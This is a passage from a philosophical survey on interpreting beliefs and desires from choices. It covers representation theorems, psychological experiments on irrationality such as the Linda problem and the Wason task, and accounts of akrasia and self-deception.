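But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overstate how far this goes. They imagine someone who wants a successful career, and claim that her preferences can't show whether she thinks snow in London and a successful career is more likely than snow in Copenhagen and a successful career. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two prospects have the same value. Every permitted change then multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so it can't reverse their order. To find which of two equally good prospects she thinks more likely, Broome joins each in turn to the same better prospect with "or". The less likely one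 makes the better combination. Preferences leave the order open only when the prospects differ in value.

The statistician Leonard Savage avoided the problem in 1954 by assuming many more preferences. He distinguished states of the world, which a person has beliefs about, from outcomes, which she values. An act assigns an outcome to each state. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that preferences obeying his axioms fit only one probability function and also fix her values, apart from the choice of scale.

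In return, he needs her to have preferences among all the ways of assigning outcomes to states, including constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. One constant act gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Describing the outcomes more carefully makes things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that lemonade is nicer on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", but then some act must produce lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

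Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even one is too many. If a woman thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, a constant act would have to give her the same outcome whether humanity was wiped out or survived for another 200,000 years. No interpreter could offer her such an act, and it is hard to believe that she must have a preference about it to have any beliefs.

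Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, is more sympathetic to Savage. The acts in Savage's theory don't have to be available to a person now, and if she cared about only two or three things, there might well be a possible act that guaranteed each of them. But most people care about too many things for this to work.

An interpreter who uses Savage's theory also has to know some of the agent's beliefs before he can set up the decision problem. The theory is plausible only if she thinks her acts don't affect which state is actual. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to ninety" as a state if she thinks quitting would make it more likely.

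Real people don't satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If "utility" includes every quirk like enjoying a bargain more on groceries, it no longer means what we ordinarily mean by desire. Theories that describe actual choices better don't help the interpreter. Prospect theory, devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which don't determine exactly what the person believes.

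Lewis would not have minded small departures from the axioms. Elliott quotes him as saying that ideal rationality takes so much memory and calculation that "we cut corners", and that common sense credits people only with "a modicum of rationality". This protects Lewis from the charge that he set the standard for having beliefs too high. But a theorem that singles out one set of probabilities for a perfect reasoner doesn't necessarily do so for someone who departs from the axioms.

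In 1999, James Joyce kept Jeffrey's theory and added facts about which propositions a person is more confident of. If these facts and her preferences meet suitable conditions, together they determine a single probability function. Joyce could take her confidence as given because he was not trying to derive belief from preference. His result does not help an interpreter who is trying to discover how confident she is.

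In 1998 Richard Bradley proposed a different solution, which added preferences among conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what offer would reveal a preference between the two conditionals.

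Davidson's interpreter might present the conditionals as sentences, but he would first have to find the speaker's word for "if". He can't define Bradley's conditionals with the Sheffer stroke, because they don't depend only on whether their parts are true. If he treats them as if they did, he loses the extra information that made the probabilities unique.

### Values that depend on the state, and a woman in a bubble

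Savage's theorem can also pick out a single set of probabilities that is wrong. Meacham and Weisberg note that it assumes an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be well or ill next month, but money is worth half as much to her when she is ill. She will prefer a bet that pays $10 if she is well to one that pays $10 if she is ill, since 0.5 × 1 is more than 0.5 × 0.5. Someone who assumed that money was always worth the same to her would conclude that she gives good health a probability of 2/3. In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by some positive number and divide the values in that state by the same number, and the results will fit her choices equally well. We could avoid the mistake by counting "$10 while ill" as a separate outcome, but Savage's theorem would then require an act that gives her "$10 while ill" in a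 state where she is well, which is impossible.

Robert Williams describes "bubble" interpretations, on which a person assigns very low probability to events outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about them. A woman who sends money to a flooded town overseas seems to want the residents to recover. On a bubble interpretation, she doubts that the town exists and wants only to perform the actions involved in sending the money.

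An example from Elliott shows how such an interpretation can fit. Few, some or most of the residents will recover, and nothing she ever sees or does will depend on which. She gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and values of 3, 6 and 9, so their average value, weighted by probability, is 7. (The remaining 0.4 covers possibilities in which her own experience is different.) If the probabilities were instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the values 7, 7 and 5, the total probability would still be 0.6 and the weighted average would still be 7, so she would behave in the same way. But she would be certain that most residents won't recover, and she wouldn't care whether few or some do.

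These two interpretations disagree about what she would prefer to be true of the town, but only about matters she can neither observe nor affect. In the example of the woman's job, both interpretations agreed about every preference. If we knew all her preferences here, we could use Savage's theorem to distinguish the two interpretations.

Elliott argues that we don't know enough of a person's choices, even if we know every physical fact. From these facts we can learn what she would do if she had different evidence, but to apply the theorems we need to know what she would choose if she had different options. If a woman goes to a Thai restaurant, we learn that she likes it best, but not how she ranks the Italian restaurant and the burger bar. We could show her that the Thai restaurant has closed, but this might change more than her options. If health inspectors closed it, she might become wary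 of eating out at all. Elliott concludes that choices do even less to fix beliefs and desires than Lewis supposed, and agrees with him that the remedy is to add constraints on what people can believe and want.

### Having beliefs and being describable as having them

Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if a theorem singled out one set of probabilities and values from a person's preferences, it would show only that she can be described as having them, not that she does. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences among actions stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and knows how to, but still prefers actions that keep her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

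An interpretationist will reply that this story is impossible, because having certain beliefs and desires just is having preferences that fit them. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is a further assumption that no theorem proves, and that it conflicts with what we know about belief. Beliefs are connected to fear, anger and memory as well as to choice. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. We could define "degree of belief" as whatever the theorem assigns, but then anyone who violates the axioms would have no degrees of belief.

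This criticism seems right against anyone who relies on choices alone. It is less damaging to Lewis, who also considered what causes a belief and how it changes with evidence. Lewis might say that the blow to Holmes's head left him in states that usually cause quite different behaviour in other people.

The rule that connects beliefs to choices is also open to question. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses a rescaling that turns each probability *p* into *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. A woman whose beliefs had these strengths would make the same choices as before if she multiplied each value by *b* − 1 instead of *b*. Perhaps this is only a change of notation, but the theorem can't show this, because it assumes the rule. Ramsey seems to have become more cautious. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped treating subjective probability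 as a psychological quantity and treated it as a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

### How far the trilemma reaches

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine existing theories and think it "foolhardy" to expect a better one, though they don't claim to have shown that no theorem could do what the interpreter needs. Weak axioms allow too many interpretations, and ordinary people don't satisfy strong ones. That is a good reason to doubt that choices alone fix beliefs and desires, but an interpreter may have other evidence.

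If the woman has seen her firm promote and dismiss equal numbers of people, Lewis's principle of charity favours the first interpretation, on which she thinks the two equally likely. (His preference for natural properties doesn't help, since both interpretations are about the same three events.) Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't apply charity until he knows how she understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any. This is a serious problem if he has to learn these things from her choices. But Lewis's principle also covers which beliefs are reasonable before any evidence, so the interpreter could start from those. Lewis would then need to explain which initial beliefs are reasonable and how the physical facts determine what her evidence is.

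The argument also assumes there is a fact about which outcome she thinks is more likely. Davidson could deny this. His comparison with temperature scales fits this case well, because an exact formula converts one interpretation into the other. Whether she thinks promotion is more likely than no change, and whether she is too optimistic about her job, would then depend on the scale.

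## Whether experiments can show that people are irrational

Representation theorems apply only to people whose preferences obey certain axioms. Psychologists report that people often break much simpler rules, including some that almost everyone accepts on reflection. These reports are awkward for Davidson and Dennett, who hold that we can attribute beliefs to people only by treating them as largely rational. If that is right, it seems that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. At most, an experiment could show that its subjects have no beliefs, but the people in these experiments plainly do have them.

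### Linda the bank teller

Whenever two things are both true, each of them is true, so the pair can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people obey this conjunction rule. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". So did 85% of a group of doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

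Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge the probability of a statement by how well it matches the description, a shortcut they call the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, their average rankings almost exactly matched the rankings by probability.

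In further versions, Tversky and Kahneman tried to make the rule harder to miss:

| Version of the question | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |

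Experts make the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors about patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of such a clot, and partial paralysis is a very unusual one. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked a typical and an unusual symptom together as more probable than the unusual one. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis and nothing else, a reading that would have made their answers reasonable, 60 said they had not.

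### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another famous experiment. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards she must turn over to find out whether the four cards follow the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because either could pair a vowel with an odd number. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

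Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that only five of 128 university students solved an abstract task of this kind. Most chose the equivalent of E and 4, or of E alone. Some students insisted that they had not needed to look at a card they had left out, even after seeing that it broke the rule.

People do far better when the rule is familiar. In one experiment, 22 of 24 participants correctly chose which envelopes to turn over to check that every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp. Richard Griggs and James Cox devised the best-known version in 1982. Participants imagined being police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed a beer, a Coke, and the ages 22 and 16. Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer and the 16, though hardly any solved the abstract version.

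People who take "if" to mean "if and only if" in the abstract task ought to turn over all four cards. Few people do, so this charitable interpretation doesn't fit most people's choices.

### Is the question at fault?

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks many of these errors come from how psychologists word their questions. He argues that our ancestors learned about risks by counting cases, so we should expect people to reason well about "3 out of 20" and badly about "15%". Samuels, Stich and Bishop describe an example in *Ending the Rationality Wars*. In 1978 researchers told staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test never misses a real case, one sick person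 and about 50 healthy ones will test positive out of every 1,000 people, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Only 18% of those asked came close to this, and 45% answered 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked other people the same question using numbers of patients, 76% got it right.

Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher second figure. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did.

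Asking for counts also reduces the error in the Linda problem, at least when the same person answers both questions. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe an experiment in which Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, and the error disappeared. Hertwig also suspected that people misread "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", for example, a guest need not be both a friend and a colleague. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether these points explained the error, so they ran new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results.

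*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the joint study with 1,032 people, each of whom answered only one question about Linda. People asked how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers gave an average estimate of 9.9, while those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" gave 18.8. The average was 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread. The effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, where the average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

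These results suggest that counting helps people notice that one group contains the other, but doesn't remove their tendency to judge by resemblance. They are weaker evidence of irrationality than the original experiment, since a person who answers only one question can't contradict herself. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews more than three decades of studies and concludes that the error is robust among both laypeople and experts. But the failure with James shows that the error also depends on the example.

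### Does charity have to give way?

Dennett once wrote that when someone's beliefs contradict one another, we can't coherently describe him in terms of beliefs and desires. Stich answers that Wason's students are a counterexample. They understand the question, believe they need to see the wrong cards, and defend this belief with some vigour. This description is coherent. Stich thinks that when we attribute beliefs to someone, we assume that she resembles us, not that she is rational. We can therefore attribute any mistake we can imagine making ourselves. This also explains why Quine was right to be suspicious of translations on which people accept blatant contradictions, since we can't easily imagine doing that.

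Dennett has also suggested that natural selection would make believers rational, because creatures with true beliefs cope better. Stich replies that natural selection can favour caution over accuracy. Rats that fall ill from radiation then avoid any distinctive food they ate up to twelve hours before. If most illnesses in the wild have nothing to do with food, this habit usually makes rats avoid harmless food, but it may still save their lives when the food is poisonous. A habit that works well in one setting can fail in another. One species of toad learns from a single bad experience not to eat a certain millipede, yet if an experimenter rolls metal pellets past it, it will keep swallowing them until it is too heavy to jump.

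L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments can reveal slips in reasoning but cannot show that people's underlying competence is irrational, because our standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions. Stich objects that people's intuitions may differ, and that Cohen gives no way to decide whose should set the standard.

How much charity should an interpreter show, then? Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five policies, from the mildest to the most severe:

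1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour in advance an interpretation on which they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead.
4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett defend the third policy and think the stricter ones prevent us from understanding people or helping them to reason better. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the principle of contradiction, so a translator who removed the contradiction would misrepresent him. By Thagard and Nisbett's standard, psychologists can also call the usual answer about Linda an error, because the representativeness heuristic explains how people arrive at it.

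The experiments seem to rule out the fifth policy, but Davidson's account does not depend on it. To find a mistake about Linda, a psychologist has to assume that the students can read, know what a bank teller is, and are trying to answer the question. She identifies one false belief by assuming many true ones, which is how Davidson thought interpretation works. The results are a bigger problem for Dennett's early claim that an irrational set of beliefs has no coherent description.

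### How much do the psychologists disagree?

Samuels and colleagues argue that most of the dispute between Gigerenzer's side and Kahneman and Tversky's disappears once we separate each side's core claims from its rhetoric. Kahneman and Tversky's core claims are that many of our judgements about probability are wrong and that heuristics often explain the errors. Gigerenzer and other evolutionary psychologists need to claim only that many such judgements are right, often because they come from mechanisms suited to our ancestors' surroundings. These claims are compatible, and the two sides seem to contradict each other only when some writers add that people have only faulty heuristics, or that nobody need worry about human rationality.

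Gigerenzer's own work presupposes that people make these errors. He teaches doctors to convert percentages into numbers of patients to improve their diagnoses. This could improve their reasoning only if something was wrong with it before. Samuels and colleagues also consider other standards of rationality, such as whether a way of thinking gives accurate results today, whether it did so where it evolved, and whether it is the best possible given its limits. They find no real disagreement about any of these.

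Gigerenzer argues that heuristics such as representativeness are too vague to explain anything. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is less sympathetic to his attack on the findings but agrees that many of the proposed heuristics have weaknesses. Gigerenzer also argues that probabilities are frequencies, so it is meaningless to give a probability to a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller, and no answer about her can break the laws of probability.

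Samuels and colleagues reply that if the question were meaningless, the right response would be "Huh?", and people who answered it would still be making a mistake. If psychologists forced people to answer "Is Linda taller than?", we would expect random replies, but 85% of people agree about Linda the bank teller. This is a good reply to Gigerenzer's claim about frequencies, but it doesn't show that the 85% understood "probable" as Tversky and Kahneman did, which an interpreter has to settle before she can call their answer a mistake.

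### Mistakes that might be reasonable

More recent defenders of human reason accept that people get wrong answers, but argue that their way of thinking is sensible given the time and effort that thinking takes. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis. The researcher describes a problem someone faces, lists the strategies that person could use and how much time and effort each takes, and works out which one would leave the person best off. The researcher then checks whether people use that strategy.

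Suppose a woman's first impression is right 70% of the time, and forming an impression takes effort she would pay 50 cents to avoid. If she forms three independent impressions and goes with the majority, she will be right 78.4% of the time. When a right answer is worth $10, one impression leaves her with $7.00 − $0.50 = $6.50 on average, and three leave her with $7.84 − $1.50 = $6.34. She does better to trust her first impression, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. When a right answer is worth $20, three impressions are better ($14.18 against $13.50).

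This approach predicts that people will make fewer errors when more is at stake. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found significantly fewer errors about Linda when they offered small rewards for a correct answer. But effort can't be the whole explanation. When Tversky and Kahneman interviewed people after the simpler versions, they found that people had generally noticed that one statement included the other, but those without training hadn't seen why this mattered.

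Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offered a similar defence of the usual answer to the card task in 1994. They argued that people choose cards as they would gather evidence about the wider world. To find out whether a mushroom makes people ill, you would talk to people who ate it and people who fell ill, not to the much larger number who are well. These two groups correspond to the E and 4 cards. But the instructions concerned only the four cards on the table.

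Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern suggest on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2022) that people who answer the Linda question are making a guess, and that a good guess has to be informative as well as likely to be true. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, give an example that makes this plausible. Suppose you think Germany has a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany" is a good guess and "Germany or Italy" is a strange one, even though it is more likely to be true.

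Dorst and Mandelkern measure the expected value of a guess as

probability × *J*ˢ,

where *s* is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out and *J* is the weight the guesser puts on being informative. If *J* is 1, only probability counts. There are four possibilities for Linda, since she may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist. "Bank teller" rules out half of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three-quarters. Say their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08. With *J* = 4, "bank teller" is worth 0.10 × 4^0.5 = 0.20 and "feminist bank teller" is worth 0.08 × 4^0.75 ≈ 0.23, so someone who knows the conjunction rule perfectly well could still prefer the second as a guess.

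Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, likes the general idea but argues that this version of it breaks some plausible constraints on good guesses. In *Experimenting With Guesses (Quillien 2025)*, people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box, and could name as many colours as they liked. When the box held five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of a fourth, the formula implied that most people would name two colours, but most named one or three. Quillien and colleagues propose instead that a guess summarises everything the speaker thinks about the chances, so naming only one of two equally likely colours would be misleading. They think this may also explain the answers about Linda, but they still call those answers mistakes, because people are giving a summary when the question asks for a probability.

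A critic will say that a clever enough theorist can make any answer look reasonable. With the probabilities above, "bank teller" is the better guess if *J* is below about 2.44, and "feminist bank teller" is better above that. A theorist who may choose *J*, or how much effort thinking takes, after hearing the answer will never find anyone irrational. The umbrella example raised the same problem, because an observer could explain the same behaviour by changing their assumptions about either what the woman wanted or how well she reasoned.

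Anyone who offers this defence has to settle these numbers on other evidence. A psychologist could estimate a person's *J* from her guesses about coloured balls and use it to predict what she will say about Linda. But Dorst and Mandelkern allow *J* to change with the context, so a failed prediction would not refute their account. The experiment with the balls is more encouraging, because it shows that theories of this kind can make definite predictions, some of which turn out to be false.

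### One answer, three interpretations

Suppose Nora takes the Linda test and says it is more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Nora may be wrong about the chances. Or she may use "probable" to mean something like "plausible, given the description", in which case what she said is true. Or she may know that "bank teller" is the safer answer but want to give an informative guess. These interpretations differ over what she believes, means and wants, which a radical interpreter has to work out together.

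Some tests would help to tell them apart:

| Test | Mistake about chances | "Probable" means plausible | Informative guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bets money on one of the statements | Bets on feminist bank teller | Bets on bank teller | Bets on bank teller |
| Someone explains the conjunction rule to her | Admits an error | Says she meant something else | Says she was only guessing |
| The extra detail is typical but unlikely | Still prefers the longer statement | Probably still prefers it | Prefers the shorter statement |

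Tversky and Kahneman's results already bear on the first two tests. When they asked people to choose a hypothetical bet instead of judging probability, the share choosing "feminist bank teller" fell from 85% to 56%. Some people may therefore have been guessing or using "probable" loosely, but a majority still chose the worse bet. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted a group of doctors with their answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, as people are when they discover a mistake. One student said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion", which sounds more like a guess. There may be no single correct interpretation of the 85%, because people gave the same answer for different reasons.

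For the third test, an experimenter needs a detail that is typical of someone but unlikely to be true of her. Tversky and Kahneman found that most students thought it more typical of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, but also thought that more actresses voted Democratic. An experimenter could describe an actress and ask whether it is more probable that she owns a bakery, or that she owns a bakery and has divorced more than four times. Nora may well choose the second if she judges by resemblance, but she should choose the first if she is making an informative guess, because the extra detail is too unlikely to be worth adding.

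Betting has a drawback as a test, because people may think harder when money is involved. A better experiment would give half the participants $10 if the statement they chose was true, and the other half $10 if it helped a stranger pick out Linda's file from several others. If most people choose "feminist bank teller" to help the stranger but "bank teller" when the reward depends on truth, they understand the chances and were probably guessing in the original experiment. If most people choose "feminist bank teller" in both groups, they are making a mistake.

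It matters to Nora whether she has misjudged a probability or was only using "probable" loosely or trying to be informative. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, one group of students put the probability of a California earthquake causing a deadly flood at 3.1% on average, while another group put the probability of a deadly flood anywhere in North America at 2.2%. If Nora judges probabilities this way, she might pay more for insurance against floods caused by earthquakes than for insurance against all floods, and a friend should explain why that is a bad deal. If she hasn't misjudged the probability, she will buy the right policy without help.

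## How a person can act against their own judgement or deceive themselves

Akrasia is acting intentionally against one's own better judgement. Suppose Ruth, a smoker who wants to quit, thinks at a party that it would be better, all things considered, not to have a cigarette, and lights one anyway. She knows what she is doing, whereas most people who get the Linda question wrong don't notice their mistake.

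Akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, is awkward for anyone who explains actions by reasons. If we say that Ruth lit the cigarette because she wanted to relax, we make the act look sensible from her point of view, even though she thought it better to abstain. An interpreter might conclude that she didn't really think so. Plato's Socrates would have agreed, because he held that nobody who believes a better course is open to her will carry on with a worse one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Weakness of Will*).

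### Three claims that seem to conflict

Davidson was sure that akrasia happens, but he could see why Socrates denied it. In 1970 he set out three claims, all of which seemed self-evident to him:

1. If someone wants to do A more than she wants to do B, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do A if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do A than B, then she wants to do A more than B.
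3. People sometimes act akratically.

Let A be abstaining and B be smoking. Claims 1 and 2 imply that if Ruth judges it better to abstain, and thinks she can, she will not intentionally smoke, but claim 3 allows that she might.

One way out is to drop claim 2, since people often think they ought to do something and don't want to. Another is to deny claim 3 by supposing that Ruth's craving overpowers her, as Medea's rage does when she begs her own hand not to kill her children. Davidson accepted that such things happen, but he thought many akratic acts were calm. He imagines lying in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up might spoil his night's sleep, so he judges it better to stay in bed. Then he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. No passion has overcome him, and his sense of duty favours getting up, against his judgement.

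Davidson argued that the three claims don't conflict. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red evening sky makes it unlikely. These statements are compatible because each is only about what one piece of evidence supports. Even "All my evidence supports rain" is a different judgement from "It will rain". In the same way, Ruth can judge that *given everything she knows* it is better to abstain, while also judging, without qualification, that it is better to smoke. Only the unqualified judgement is tied to what she wants and does. She hasn't contradicted herself, but she has broken Davidson's principle of continence, that we should do whatever we judge best in the light of all the available reasons.

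This makes the akratic person less conflicted than she seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on Davidson's account she reaches an unqualified conclusion in favour of what she does. But Ruth may well think "I shouldn't be doing this", without qualification, as she strikes the match. An interpreter would also need some evidence that she judges smoking to be better. If his only evidence is that she smokes, claims 1 and 2 will hold whatever anyone does.

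### A cause that is not a reason

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson (1982) asks how someone can ignore her own principle of acting on her best judgement. He borrows an example from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path.

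Everything he does so far has a reason. But suppose he also thinks that going back isn't worth the time and trouble, and goes back anyway. He weighed his desire to move the branch against the inconvenience and judged that the inconvenience mattered more. The same desire then caused him to ignore his principle of acting on such judgements, though it gave him no reason to give up that principle. Davidson concludes that in irrationality of this kind, a mental state causes something for which it is not a reason. Wishful thinking is a simpler case. If a young man believes he has shapely calves only because he wishes he had them, his wish causes the belief but is not evidence for it.

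One person's mental state often causes another's without being a reason for it. If you grow a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish makes her want to see the flower, but it isn't her reason for coming in, and she may not know about it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if her mind has parts. One part of Ruth's mind would contain her judgement that she should abstain, her beliefs about lung cancer and her memory of a promise to her daughter. Another would contain her desire for a cigarette and her belief that it will relax her. Both would contain her belief that there is a packet in her coat, since the parts can overlap. The parts are not little people, but each has to be more coherent than the whole mind, because otherwise dividing the mind would explain nothing.

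An interpreter can then apply charity, which requires coherence, to each part. Davidson admits that this is hard to reconcile with applying charity to the whole person, because the division is meant to allow conflicts that an interpreter following charity would avoid attributing. Ruth's smoking turns out to be rational if the interpreter explains it too well, but if he attributes incoherence to her too freely, he loses the background of sensible attitudes that made it look irrational.

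John Heil objected that the divided mind is implausible once we replace the metaphor with a literal account, and that other models can explain irrationality without it. Amen defends Davidson on both points in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. The case for explaining irrationality without dividing the mind is strongest for self-deception.

### Carlos and his driving test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, the traditional view is that deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else. The self-deceiver knows or believes the truth and intentionally gets herself to believe the opposite. It is hard to see how she could hold both beliefs, or how her plan could work when she knows about it. Philosophers who accept the traditional view usually separate the deceiver from the deceived, for example by spreading the deception over time. Someone with a bad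 memory might write the wrong date for an unpleasant meeting in next year's diary, expecting to have forgotten the right date by the time she reads it.

Davidson (1985), in *Deception and Division*, thinks the harder cases are those where the two beliefs exist side by side. In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice, and his instructor is discouraging, but he knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He knows that the evidence as a whole points to failure, but this thought is painful, so he has a motive for believing that he will pass. He dwells on the encouraging signs until he does believe it. Davidson insists that Carlos remains aware of the evidence against him, because that awareness keeps him trying to push it away.

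Carlos may believe that he will pass and also believe that he won't, but nobody could believe the obvious contradiction "I will pass and I won't". Davidson therefore places a boundary between the two beliefs, with Carlos's confidence on one side and his usual rule of believing what his total evidence supports on the other. Davidson calls such boundaries "conceptual aids to the coherent description of genuine irrationalities" and says that we do not discover them by introspection. That makes it doubtful whether there is any fact about where Carlos's boundary runs, beyond what an interpreter needs to make sense of him.

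A person can persist in an error without deceiving himself. Davidson once came home from work at Princeton and found his neighbour's wife in the living room. He wasn't surprised, because she often visited. She offered him a drink. He noticed that someone had moved the furniture and that some of it was new, and he found an explanation for each of these things before he realised he was in the house next door. He had reasoned badly, but he had never treated what he saw as evidence that he was in the wrong house, so he had not held his belief against evidence he recognised.

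### Bias without a plan

Mele (1997) argues in *Real self-deception* that most self-deception needs neither a plan nor a divided mind. He gives four conditions that together suffice for it: the person acquires a false belief, her desires bias how she treats the relevant information, this biased treatment causes the belief, and the information she has supports the opposite. Suppose Sam's wife often comes home late, and a friend has seen her at the theatre with another man. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, so she can't be having one if she goes out with the man in public. He misreads the evidence because he wants her to be faithful, without ever having concluded that she is unfaithful.

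An experiment by Ziva Kunda shows how this might work. She gave 161 students an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but among men the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When the article described only modest dangers, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who felt threatened may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. As Mele points out, neither explanation requires them to have believed the article first and then talked themselves out of it.

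Davidson would object that someone who didn't realise the evidence was against her would have no motive to distort it. Mele replies that evidence can be threatening even to someone who doesn't think it outweighs the evidence on the other side. To have a motive, Carlos needs only to be afraid that he might fail.

Psychologists have looked for people who hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim found that people who failed to recognise a recording of their own voice still showed changes in their skin that usually accompany recognition. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people keep an arm in cold water for as long as they could bear, then told some that high tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart and others that low tolerance was. On a second trial, people seem to have tried to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied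 trying. Mele thinks neither result shows a hidden belief, because a bodily response can occur without one, and a person can act on a motive without believing, at any level, that she is doing so.

*Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* discusses Neil Levy's argument that people with anosognosia, who deny an illness or disability, hold contradictory beliefs, since they also behave as if they were somehow aware of it. Such behaviour is richer evidence than a change in the skin, but "somehow aware" could describe a suspicion as well as a belief. For people like Carlos and Sam, Mele's explanation seems better than Davidson's because it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions.

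It doesn't cover Ruth at the party, who has no false belief. Mele has argued that in akrasia the strength of a desire can fail to match how highly the person rates its object, particularly when the object is within reach. That amounts to giving up Davidson's claim 2, because it allows Ruth to want the cigarette more even though she thinks, without qualification, that she should abstain.

### Broken resolutions

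Richard Holton argued in 1999 that people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's judgement (akrasia). A resolution, in his sense, is an intention to hold out against expected temptation. If Ruth smokes while thinking she should quit, she is akratic. On Holton's account, she is weak-willed only if she also gave up a resolution too readily, for example by resolving on New Year's Day to quit and giving in on the third.

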